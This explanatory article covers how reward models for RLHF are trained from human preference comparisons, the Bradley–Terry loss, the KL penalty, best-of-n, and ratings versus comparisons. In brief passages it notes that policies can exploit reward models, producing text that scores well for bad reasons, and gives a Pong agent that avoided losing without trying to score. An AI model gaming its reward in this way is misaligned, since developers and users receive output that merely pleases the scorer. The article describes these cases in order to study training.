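# Reward models trained on human preferences: why a separate model is used in language-model fine-tuning, and what it can and cannot capture

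## What is a reward model, and where does it fit in training a language model?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a possible answer and returns a single number. Developers train it on human judgements, usually choices between two answers to the same prompt, so that the answers people would prefer get higher numbers. They then train another network, the language model that people will use, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

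The method suits tasks where quality is easy to recognise but hard to define. A program can check whether a sum is right, but it is much harder to write one that checks whether a summary omits something important or a refusal is needlessly curt. People may also struggle to write an ideal answer from scratch, but choosing the better of two drafts is often far easier, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

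### Language models as policies

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. For example, if the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the answer has a probability of 0.09. So for any prompt, the model defines a distribution over answers, with a few fairly likely ones and an enormous number of very unlikely ones.

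In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) treats a language model as a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the answer as the action. "The policy" therefore means the language model being trained. Preference training moves probability from some of its answers to others.

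### One prompt through the pipeline

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a twenty-year-old man asks for tips for his first ever date, which is the next day. The two of them will cycle half an hour to the beach, and he is nervous and excited. The model has to summarise the post in fewer than 48 tokens.

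Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, mostly from the web. Pretraining gives the model most of its knowledge, but the model only continues the prompts it is given. In an example from Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book (2026), the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, followed by text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began. A pretrained model could just as easily continue the beach post with a stranger's reply as with a summary.

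Next comes supervised fine-tuning. People supply demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers, and the model trains on these by the same next-token prediction. For the Reddit task, the demonstrations were summaries that posters had written of their own posts. The fine-tuned model wrote a serviceable summary of the beach post. It mentioned the poster's date with a girl he had met a few days earlier and the question of what to bring and do, but left out that this was his first date and that he was nervous. Stiennon and colleagues see a general weakness in training by imitation, because the objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking a different synonym, and it pushes the model towards poor demonstrations as well as good ones.

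Labellers read a post and two summaries of it, then pick the better summary. This produces a preference pair, which is two answers to the same prompt, one labelled as chosen and the other as rejected. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such comparisons. To get more pairs from each reading, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had labellers rank between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

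To build the reward model, developers copy the fine-tuned language model and replace the layer that produces next-token probabilities with one that has a single output. The network takes the post and a summary as input and returns a number, which is meaningless at first. Training adjusts the network until the chosen summary in each pair tends to score higher than the rejected one. The gap between the two scores represents the odds that a labeller would prefer one to the other. Because the network starts as a language model, it doesn't have to learn English from a few tens of thousands of comparisons. The reward model can also be much smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters to train policies of up to 175 billion.

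Finally, the developers optimise the policy against the reward model. This stage needs only prompts, not demonstrations or labels. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. After this training, the summary of the beach post mentioned the first ever date, the cycling and the nerves. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for demonstrations, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the final optimisation.

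### The reinforcement learning step

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and the environment returns rewards. In *Reward Modeling*, Lambert gives the reward model the environment's role, except that developers build it from human preferences. The interaction is simpler than in a game because each episode consists of one prompt, one answer from the policy (the language model being trained) and one score for the whole answer. The answer does not affect which prompt comes next.

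Training repeatedly samples an answer, scores it, and adjusts the policy's weights so that answers with better scores than expected become more likely and answers with worse scores become less likely. Ziegler and colleagues ran this loop for two million sampled answers. Like most of the early work on language models, theirs used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far any one update can move the policy. Nobody has to supply a correct answer, but the policy must sometimes produce a better one by itself. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to these methods, notes that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". This is a large part of why supervised fine-tuning comes first.

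This kind of training is online, meaning that the reward model scores new answers from the current policy. Offline training uses only a fixed set of preference pairs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not use a separate reward model, is usually offline.

Developers also have to decide whether to keep collecting human comparisons while the policy trains. As the policy changes, its answers become less like the ones labellers originally compared, so the reward model has to score kinds of text it wasn't trained on. Ziegler and colleagues tested whether it helps to keep sending new answers to labellers and retraining the reward model on the results. It helped with Reddit summaries, where labellers preferred the policy trained with refreshed comparisons 71% of the time. It made no visible difference when the task was only to continue a passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive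 style.

### What the training maximises

The reward model's score would be a risky target if it were the only one. The reward model is an approximation, fitted to a limited set of answers, and a policy that can move anywhere may end up producing text that scores well for bad reasons. The usual objective therefore has a second term:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy π gives to it, r is the reward model's score, and E means the average over many prompts and answers. The reference model, π_ref, is the policy as it was before preference training, normally the supervised fine-tuned model. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Researchers estimate it in nats by sampling answers from the current policy, dividing each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference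 model, and averaging the natural logarithms of these ratios. At a divergence of 1 nat, the policy's answers are on (geometric) average about 2.7 times as likely as they were under the reference model, and at 5 nats they are about 150 times as likely.

The left-hand term rewards high scores, the right-hand term penalises distance from the reference model, and β sets the penalty per nat. Liu and colleagues give a formula for the policy that would maximise this objective exactly. It multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by e raised to the power r/β, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The smaller β is, the more a difference in scores affects the probabilities. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as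 likely when β is 0.1.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on. The style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because labellers judged only style. Ouyang and colleagues tried adding a term for ordinary next-token prediction, to limit the drops in performance they had seen on standard language benchmarks.

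The reward score rises more slowly as the model moves further from the reference model. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, for much of training, the score rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence between the two models. Doubling the gain in score therefore requires about four times the divergence.

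### Best-of-n

The simplest way to use a reward model is to sample n answers to a prompt, score each one, and keep the highest-scoring answer. This doesn't change the policy's weights, but if n is 16, the policy has to generate sixteen answers for every prompt. Optimising the policy against the reward model instead uses the extra compute up front, during training.

Best-of-n needs no reinforcement learning, so it is a convenient way to test how well a score works as a target. Stiennon and colleagues used it to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an older automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. As the number of candidate summaries grew, choosing by ROUGE stopped improving quality sooner, and at a much lower level, than choosing by the reward models. Rejection sampling falls between best-of-n and reinforcement learning, as developers keep the highest-scoring answers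 and then fine-tune the model on them.

### Where the method came from

The statistical method behind reward models dates from 1952, when Bradley and Terry published a model for turning paired comparisons into scores on a common scale. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to train agents for Atari games and simulated robots from people's choices between short video clips. They likened the scores to Elo ratings in chess. Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to language models two years later. In a 2020 study, labellers compared models' summaries of Reddit posts with the posters' own. They preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback 61% of the time, and those from a supervised model ten times its size 43% of the time. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI extended the approach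 to a general assistant, InstructGPT, whose 1.3-billion-parameter version labellers preferred to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The same year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained assistants to be helpful and harmless, updating both the reward model and the policy with fresh comparisons roughly every week. OpenAI then trained ChatGPT with InstructGPT's methods, changing only some details of the data collection.

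### The reward model's place in 2026

Training pipelines have since grown longer, and the reward model now has a smaller part in them. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer, so developers can use the result as the reward for reinforcement learning instead of a learned score. *What Broke & Why* notes that such work often skips preference training.

Reward models are still used where no such check exists. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe an eight-stage recipe from Amazon that starts with supervised fine-tuning, continues with six rounds of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use, and ends with RLHF. They put the reward model last because its score is especially easy to exploit, and starting late shortens the time in which training can push the policy to exploit it. They chose online training over DPO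 so that the reward model would score the policy's own answers. They collected no new human judgements and used an openly available reward model with 8 billion parameters.

That last stage raised the model's win rate on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard v2 benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%, and on its hard prompts from 83.1% to 89.1%. Scores on the mathematics and instruction-following tests that the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. As one would expect, the gains came in open-ended writing and chat. The team had to choose its prompts carefully, though, because the reward model could not reliably judge answers to prompts with complex constraints.

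### Why the extra model, and what does its number mean?

Why anyone trains a separate reward model needs explaining, because the preference pairs already contain every choice the labellers made, and DPO trains the policy directly on those pairs. A reward model takes extra time and computing power, and introduces its own errors.

A reward model's scores are useful for comparing answers to the same prompt. The model is trained on such comparisons, which determine the gaps between scores but not the scores themselves. Chang and colleagues ran their reward model over several public sets of preference pairs. The answers people had chosen in HH-RLHF scored −4.2 on average, while the answers people had rejected in Arena Human Preference scored 12.1. Chang and colleagues warn against concluding that the rejected answers were far better than the chosen ones, because the scores have no shared zero.

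The gap between two responses' scores is only a prediction about which one certain people would choose. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their own labellers and researchers. They had about 40 labellers, who agreed with one another 73% of the time.

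## Why not ask people to judge every answer?

A reward model's score only predicts what certain people would choose. Asking those people to judge every answer, and using their judgements as the reward, would avoid the reward model's own errors, but a full training run produces more answers than people can look at. Reinforcement learning improves a policy in small steps, and each step needs a fresh batch of answers.

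### Recognising what nobody can demonstrate

Christiano and colleagues give the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. Someone would have to write the reward as a formula based on the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula tends to produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what the designer wanted. But a person watching the robot could easily tell whether it had succeeded.

Another option is to demonstrate the task and train the robot to imitate it. That works if a person can perform the task, but nobody can demonstrate how to move a body that has dozens of joints and doesn't resemble a human one. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which people trained an agent by giving it feedback and then tried the task themselves. The agent did better than its trainers, whereas imitation would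 have trained it only to match them.

The contrast is less stark for language, since people can write summaries and answer questions. Even so, labellers gave the top mark of 7 out of 7 to 45% of the Reddit summaries from the larger feedback-trained model of Stiennon and colleagues, compared with 23% of the summaries that posters had written and 20% of those from a model of the same size trained to imitate the posters. Reddit posters are not professional summarisers, so their summaries are fairly easy to beat. Ouyang and colleagues paid labellers to write their demonstrations, and labellers still preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time over a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations.

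Neither result shows that an hour of comparing answers improves a model more than an hour of writing them. InstructGPT was trained on the demonstrations as well as the rankings, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations for comparison.

Imitation probably falls short for other reasons too. Lambert points out in the RLHF Book that imitation adjusts the model one token at a time towards a specific text, whereas preference training works on whole answers and also gives the model examples of what to avoid. Imitation also trains the model to continue text that a person wrote, but in use the model has to continue its own text, so an early mistake can lead it to produce text unlike anything it trained on. Stiennon and colleagues expected this to matter most for long answers.

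Judging is not always easy, though. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 40,476 comparisons that required more than 6,400 annotators. They needed a relevant degree to judge science answers and experience as software engineers to judge code.

### An hour of feedback

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested how well agents could learn from a small amount of human judgement. They trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, and hid the true score from them. While an agent trained, the system sent a person pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, with each clip lasting one or two seconds. The person picked the better clip, called a tie or declined to compare them. The reward model kept training on all the comparisons collected so far.

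Most of the judges were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

On the robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also replaced the person with a program that always picked the clip with the higher true score. With 1,400 of the program's labels, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward. They suggest that the learned reward may have given credit for the behaviour that usually comes before success, which would make it easier to learn from.

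The Atari results, from 5,500 human comparisons per game, were mixed:

- On most games, human labels worked about as well as the program's labels or slightly worse. The program's labels were enough to match or approach ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but not on Breakout or Space Invaders.
- On Q*bert, the agent trained by people never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.
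- On Enduro, a racing game, human feedback beat the standard algorithm trained on the true score. An agent exploring at random rarely manages to pass another car, but people rewarded any progress towards passing one.

Each result with human judges comes from a single run, so the differences between individual games may partly be luck.

The researchers meant the method for tasks with no score, and they used it to teach two behaviours they had no formula for. With 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips and land upright. They taught another robot to move forward on one leg with 800 comparisons.

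In the experiments, people judged less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments. The team estimates that the learned reward cut the human interaction needed by a factor of roughly 1,000. For an Atari game, they estimate that five hours of labelling cost $36 at the US minimum wage and a day of computing cost $25. A thousand times as much labelling would have cost about $36,000. Once labour costs about as much as computing, there is less to gain from reducing the labelling further.

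Training a reward model reduces the number of judgements people must make because it uses each judgement more than once. A judgement given directly as a reward applies only to the attempt being judged, but one used to train the model shifts the predicted reward of every similar attempt, including ones the agent has yet to make.

### Why the timing of the comparisons mattered

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, using the program as the judge. In one test, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score any, so its volleys repeated the same sequence of events endlessly.

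The early clips all showed an agent that played badly, so the reward model captured only part of what makes good play, and the agent maximised that part. The full method therefore collects comparisons throughout training, but the number per step roughly halves each time the length of training doubles.

The full method trained three reward models and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. In another test, choosing pairs at random worked better on some tasks, even though the full method's approach seems a sensible way to use scarce labels. Longer clips gave the reward model more information than single frames did, though less per frame, and people needed some time just to work out what was happening in very short clips. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of numerical ratings mainly because people made comparisons more consistently.

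### The sum for language models

A summary takes longer to judge than a two-second clip. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons, which took "thousands of labeler hours". If that means 2,000 hours, a low estimate, each comparison took a little under two minutes on average. Each of their reinforcement learning runs then produced a million summaries, about 15 for every human comparison.

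If people had judged all of those summaries at the same pace, comparing each with a fixed alternative, one run would have taken about 31,000 hours, or 17 years of full-time work for one person. Comparing the new summaries with each other in pairs would have halved the time.

Hiring more people would only partly help, because the policy cannot generate its next batch until people have judged the last one. The larger model trained on batches of 256 summaries. Forty labellers working at once would need about 12 minutes for each batch. The run had nearly 4,000 batches, so labelling them all would take about a month of round-the-clock work. The researchers would have to start again whenever they changed a setting.

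Labellers could have worked faster, but quality would probably have suffered. Before seeing a post, they wrote down what they took each summary of it to mean, which helped expose ambiguities. Stiennon and colleagues introduced closer supervision because an earlier project had produced summaries that its labellers liked but its researchers thought fairly poor.

The comparison is closer for InstructGPT. Labellers read roughly 130,000 to 300,000 answers, at four to nine per prompt, to provide the reward model's training data. Each reinforcement learning run used 256,000 answers, so judging every answer directly might have needed no more human reading for a single run. The reward model saved work because Ouyang and colleagues reused it for six runs, training policies of three sizes, each with and without the next-token prediction term. Together these runs needed about 1.5 million scores, and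 none had to wait for labellers.

Recent training recipes use many more judgements per prompt. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an open model from NVIDIA trained with a generative reward model, which writes out an assessment of two answers before scoring them. At each step, the policy writes 16 answers to each of 128 prompts. The reward model compares each answer with the next, and the last with the first, making 16 pairs per prompt. It judges each pair in both orders because the order can affect the scores, which brings the total to 4,096 judgements per step.

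The human data for this reward model included the comparisons collected by Wang and colleagues, who had three to five people judge each pair. Their annotators made about 120,000 to 200,000 judgements, as many as the reward model makes in 30 to 50 steps.

In that dataset, a conversation and its two candidate answers average about 6,000 characters, which takes roughly four minutes to read. At that rate, people would need about 270 hours to judge the answers for one training step, or half that if they needed to see each pair only once. One pass over 40,000 prompts takes more than 300 steps.

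This schedule takes 16 comparisons per prompt, whereas comparing every pair of the 16 answers would take 120. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports comparing every pair of answers to each prompt to get a better training signal. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) uses fewer comparisons by comparing each answer with one fixed answer from another model. Its training data still includes newly collected preferences, so the reward model extends human judgement to more answers but still depends on it.

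### Other uses for a trained judge

A stored preference pair records a choice between two particular answers, but a reward model can score new ones. Chang and colleagues trained on 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, but not on its answers or labels. In the alignment runs in *RLBFF* (2025), the policy made three passes over the data and wrote four answers to each prompt on each pass, which gave it 12 answers per prompt to learn from.

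Developers can also test a reward model before relying on it, by comparing its predictions with human judgements left out of its training. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups and repeatedly trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of labellers in the unseen group 69.6% of the time. Labellers agreed with one another at a similar rate, so on answers like those in the training data, a reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller's opinion would have.

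A reward model is useful for small decisions that would not justify a round of labelling. Ouyang and colleagues used reward scores to choose between versions of their supervised model, because the scores predicted human preferences better than the usual measure of training error. Two of them also spent an hour each trying to write the best instructions for GPT-3, and the team used reward scores to pick the winner.

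Reward models can also filter text. Best-of-n uses their scores to choose among a policy's answers, and the same scores can help check training data. Stiennon and colleagues had removed very short and very long summaries from their demonstrations. Their reward model later scored the discarded summaries more than 0.5 lower on average. A difference of 0.5 lowers the predicted odds that a labeller will prefer a summary by a factor of about 1.6.

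### Averaging out the labellers' noise

When a person judges an answer directly, any mistake they make goes into training. A reward model fits one set of weights to tens of thousands of judgements from many people, so unrelated errors, such as one labeller misreading a summary and another clicking the wrong button, tend to cancel out.

Stiennon and colleagues found that a single labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three labellers did so 77% of the time. If each labeller had independently had a 72% chance of agreeing on every comparison, the majority would have reached 81%. The smaller gain suggests that some comparisons are difficult for everyone, or that labellers sometimes make the same mistake. Combining labellers' choices can't remove errors that most of them share, so the reward model learns those too.

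Despite the gain from using three labellers, the team usually collected only one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons, relying on the reward model to do much of the averaging. Removing the labellers who agreed least with the others did not improve the reward model's accuracy, and including low-confidence labels was still better than leaving them out. Each doubling of the number of comparisons raised accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points.

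Other teams deal with noise more explicitly. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that one careless click on an easy pair would not distort the scores too much. For each pair, Wang and colleagues averaged the three judgements that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even those three were far apart.

That last step may discard real differences in preference as well as mistakes. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports that graders disagreed on about 20–30% of a sample of preference data, usually where the prompt was subjective, difficult or obscure. Disagreement on a difficult prompt may mean that one grader is wrong, but two graders who disagree on a subjective prompt may both be reporting their preferences accurately, and an average of the two may describe neither person.

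## Why compare pairs of answers, and how do comparisons become a score?

Most developers ask people to choose between two answers, even though a mark out of five for each answer would seem to carry more information and a model could learn to predict it directly. They do this largely because people use marks differently. One person may give a 3 to an answer that another would give a 4, so an average of marks mixes the quality of the answers with the labellers' habits. When comparing two answers, a strict labeller and a generous one can still agree on which is better.

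### How far marks drift

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three types of painting. The experts first marked the paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of the same paintings. A side panel explained what each mark meant, but the experts' average marks still ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 only 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time.

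The team then used the marks to work out which painting each expert would have chosen in every pair. All five experts agreed on 28.7% of pairs by this method, and on 42.4% when they compared the paintings directly. Direct comparison helped most with overall quality and artistic conception, where the marking guidelines left the most room for interpretation. Although this study used paintings, people who score chatbot answers face much the same problem of vague standards.

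Comparisons took up 108 of the 115 hours of expert time, because 50 paintings form far more than 50 pairs. (The advantage remained when the team equalised the number of judgements.) Preference datasets for language models mostly avoid this extra work because they often have only two answers, and so one pair, per prompt.

Uneven scales can cause problems even when the scores are perfectly accurate. In one test, Christiano and colleagues trained their reward model to predict the true score of each video clip instead of the winner of each pair. Training on comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the scores varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. On the Atari games, where the team had reduced the rewards to little more than their signs, neither method was consistently better.

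### Marks can work too

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) compared ratings with pairwise choices on the same prompts and answers, using a predecessor of the HelpSteer3-Preference dataset. Three to five annotators rated each answer for helpfulness. Annotators also chose between the two answers to each prompt and recorded how strongly they preferred the one they chose. The team trained one reward model to predict the ratings and others to predict the choices, all starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

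On RewardBench, a test made of pairs of answers with a known better answer, the model trained on marks scored 93.0. The best model trained only on choices scored 92.7, using information about how strong each preference was. Without that information, the score was 91.5. Training on the marks first and then on the choices gave 93.7.

So comparisons have no built-in advantage when the marks are good. These marks were unusually clean, though, because several people marked each answer and the team removed outliers before averaging, which takes out much of the drift. Comparisons can also record small differences that a five-point scale is too coarse to show. When two answers had the same helpfulness mark, annotators still preferred one overall 45.5% of the time.

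People's ratings of individual answers can conflict with their choices between them. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 and separate choices for the same answers, and the two disagreed in 58% of human comparisons. That figure includes pairs with equal ratings where people still picked a winner, and the conflicts tended to involve answers of similar quality. But some conflicts arose because people focused on different things in the two tasks. They gave higher ratings to answers packed with more information, and favoured accuracy when they saw two answers side by side.

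This makes it hard to say which method trains the better model. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons and another on marks, both from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of several answers. When people judged the results by comparing answers, the model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on marks by 5.3. When people judged by giving marks, the improvements were about 4 and 5 points, respectively.

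According to Lambert, developers commonly train on comparisons and keep any marks as extra information. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) describes a dataset for open-ended questions that includes both comparisons and 25 marks for each answer, so that researchers can study how much opinions vary.

### From wins and losses to scores

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has a strength, which is a positive number, and that its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths:

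P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

An answer with a strength of 3 would therefore beat an answer with a strength of 1 in three comparisons out of four.

A neural network's output can be any number, including a negative one, so the strength is written as p = e^r, where r is the score. This is always positive. Substituting it into the formula and dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives:

P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

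Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and each extra point of difference multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring answer by about 2.7.

This assumption lets the model predict comparisons that nobody has made. If people prefer A to B by 3 to 1, and B to C by 2 to 1, they should prefer A to C by 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. Real preferences may not follow this rule, especially when different people care about different things. But individuals can be fairly consistent. Among the painting experts, circular choices (A over B, B over C, but C over A) made up 0.10% to 4.47% of triples, depending on the expert.

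Training looks for the network weights that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, the probability of all of them together is the product of their separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum, and changing the sign turns the task into minimising a loss. For each pair, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

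### A worked example

Suppose a reward model gives two summaries scores of 1.2 and 0.2. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a labeller will choose the first summary is 0.73. If the labeller chooses it, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller chooses the second summary, the gap between the chosen and rejected scores is −1, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31.

Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The strength of this push is the size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap. It equals 1 − σ(gap), the probability the model had assigned to the labeller preferring the rejected answer.

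| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted probability of the labeller's choice | Loss | Push to widen the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The push shrinks as the gap grows in the right direction, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model gets wrong. But a careless label on an obvious pair makes the model look badly wrong, so it produces nearly the largest possible push. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which reduces the push from 0.95 to 0.44 at a gap of −3.

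When labellers disagree, their labels push the gap in opposite directions and partly cancel. If 73% of labellers prefer the first summary, then at a gap of 1, 73% of the labels push to widen the gap with a strength of 0.27, and 27% push to narrow it with a strength of 0.73. These pushes balance, so the gap settles at 1. The average loss there is 0.58, whereas a more confident prediction, with a gap of 3, would have an average loss of 0.86. Yes-or-no labels can therefore teach a model *how much* people favour one answer. But if every labeller picks the same answer, no label pushes to narrow the gap, and more training keeps widening it.

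### The network that produces the score

Language models are usually transformers, a kind of neural network that turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The list for a token depends on that token and everything before it, so the list for the last token can reflect the whole prompt and answer. A language model uses this last list to predict the next token. A reward model instead multiplies each number in it by a learned weight and adds the results to get the score. This step is a single linear layer, which Lambert describes as the most common design.

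The network scores each answer in a pair separately, together with the prompt, and only the loss compares the two. The finished model can therefore score a single answer, which according to Wang and colleagues takes about as much computation as generating one token.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second generation of language models, describes starting the reward models from versions of the chat model. The developers did this so that the reward models would contain the same knowledge as the chat model, because a reward model without that knowledge might give higher scores to answers with made-up facts. They trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, on more than a million of their own comparisons and some public ones.

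Developers usually make just one pass over the data. Each label shows only which answer won, which is at most one bit of information, and a network with billions of weights can easily memorise the winners instead of learning what made them better. The Llama 2 team saw overfitting when they trained for longer. Wang and colleagues found that a second pass over their comparisons sharply raised the loss on held-out pairs, although they used two passes for the model they trained on marks instead of comparisons.

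### Rankings of several answers

When labellers rank several answers at once, as InstructGPT's did, each answer appears in several pairs. In a ranking of nine, each appears in eight, so if developers shuffle all the pairs into one dataset, a single pass trains the reward model on each answer eight times. InstructGPT's developers found that their reward model overfitted when they did this.

They solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch and averaging their losses. The network processes each of the nine answers once, and all 36 gaps are calculated from those nine scores. Averaging also gives every prompt equal weight, so a ranking of nine doesn't count six times as much as a ranking of four. The change prevented the overfitting and made the model much more accurate on new pairs.

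The ranking can also be modelled as a whole. The Plackett–Luce model treats it as a series of choices, in which the labeller picks the best of all the answers, then the best of those left, and so on. If three answers score 2, 1 and 0, the labeller picks the top one first with a probability of 0.67, then picks the second over the third with a probability of 0.73. Multiplying these gives the full ranking a probability of 0.49. With only two answers, the Plackett–Luce model is the same as the Bradley–Terry model.

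### How strongly people prefer the winner

The standard loss treats a narrow win and a landslide alike. Llama 2's annotators recorded whether the chosen answer was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better, and the developers used this by subtracting a margin from the gap:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

The margin m is larger for stronger preferences, so the model has to separate those pairs further to get the same loss. For example, if the preferred answer scores 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31 with no margin and 2.13 with a margin of 3. The Llama 2 team found that the margin made their helpfulness model more accurate, especially on clearly different answers. However, with a margin, the gap between two scores no longer directly gives the odds that people will prefer one answer to the other.

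Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because, as Lambert notes, it helped less as the amount of data grew. Annotators still recorded four levels of preference, but according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the developers trained only on pairs where the chosen answer was rated better or significantly better.

Wang and colleagues got no overall benefit from the margin either. Their model scored 91.5 on RewardBench with it, the same as with the ordinary loss. They did better by multiplying the loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3, which is like showing the model a strong preference three times. This is the version that scored 92.7. It doesn't require any particular gap between the two answers' scores, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* suggests that it may also be less affected by labelling errors, since people make fewer mistakes about large differences.

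Strength labels can vary from person to person, just as marks do. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) proposes also comparing pairs of preferences to identify the stronger one. The gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers in the weaker preference then becomes the minimum gap for the stronger one, so nobody has to choose a fixed margin for each label.

### What the number means

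If the two summaries had scored 101.2 and 100.2 instead of 1.2 and 0.2, the predicted probability and the loss would have been the same. Training only compares answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt, and a different constant to all the scores for another, would not change the fit.

Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't affect best-of-n, which only compares answers to one prompt. It also doesn't change which policy is optimal under the usual objective with a KL penalty, because the constant cancels out when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. But doubling all the scores does change the optimal policy, in the same way as halving β, the weight on the KL penalty.

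Developers often choose the zero point of the scores for convenience. InstructGPT's developers shifted the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged 0, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled their scores to a mean of 0 and a constant spread. Neither step shows how good an answer has to be to get a positive score.

Wang and colleagues' best reward model gave RewardBench answers scores from −33.5 to about 2.7. An answer scoring −15 was as likely to be the better one in its pair as the worse. Their model trained on marks was much easier to interpret, because its scores mostly stayed between 0 and 4 and a 4 meant a perfectly helpful answer. That makes it more suitable for filtering training data, where developers may want to discard everything below a certain standard.

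An answer can win a comparison without being good. One example in the annotators' guidelines asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1pm in San Francisco. The two answers are 8pm and 10pm, but the correct time is 4am or 5am the next day. The annotators could declare both answers invalid, and the team left those judgements out. Without that option, annotators would have to choose one of the wrong times. In 35% of Llama 2's safety comparisons, both answers were unsafe. As Oprea and Bâra (2026) put it in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, the model learns how to rank two options, not what makes a response good in an absolute sense.

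To get a meaningful scale, developers also need some absolute judgements. Zhao and colleagues chose a few paintings in each group whose marks the experts largely agreed on, and used them to anchor the scores calculated from comparisons. With these anchors, two ways of calculating the scores differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.28 without them.

### How disagreement limits accuracy

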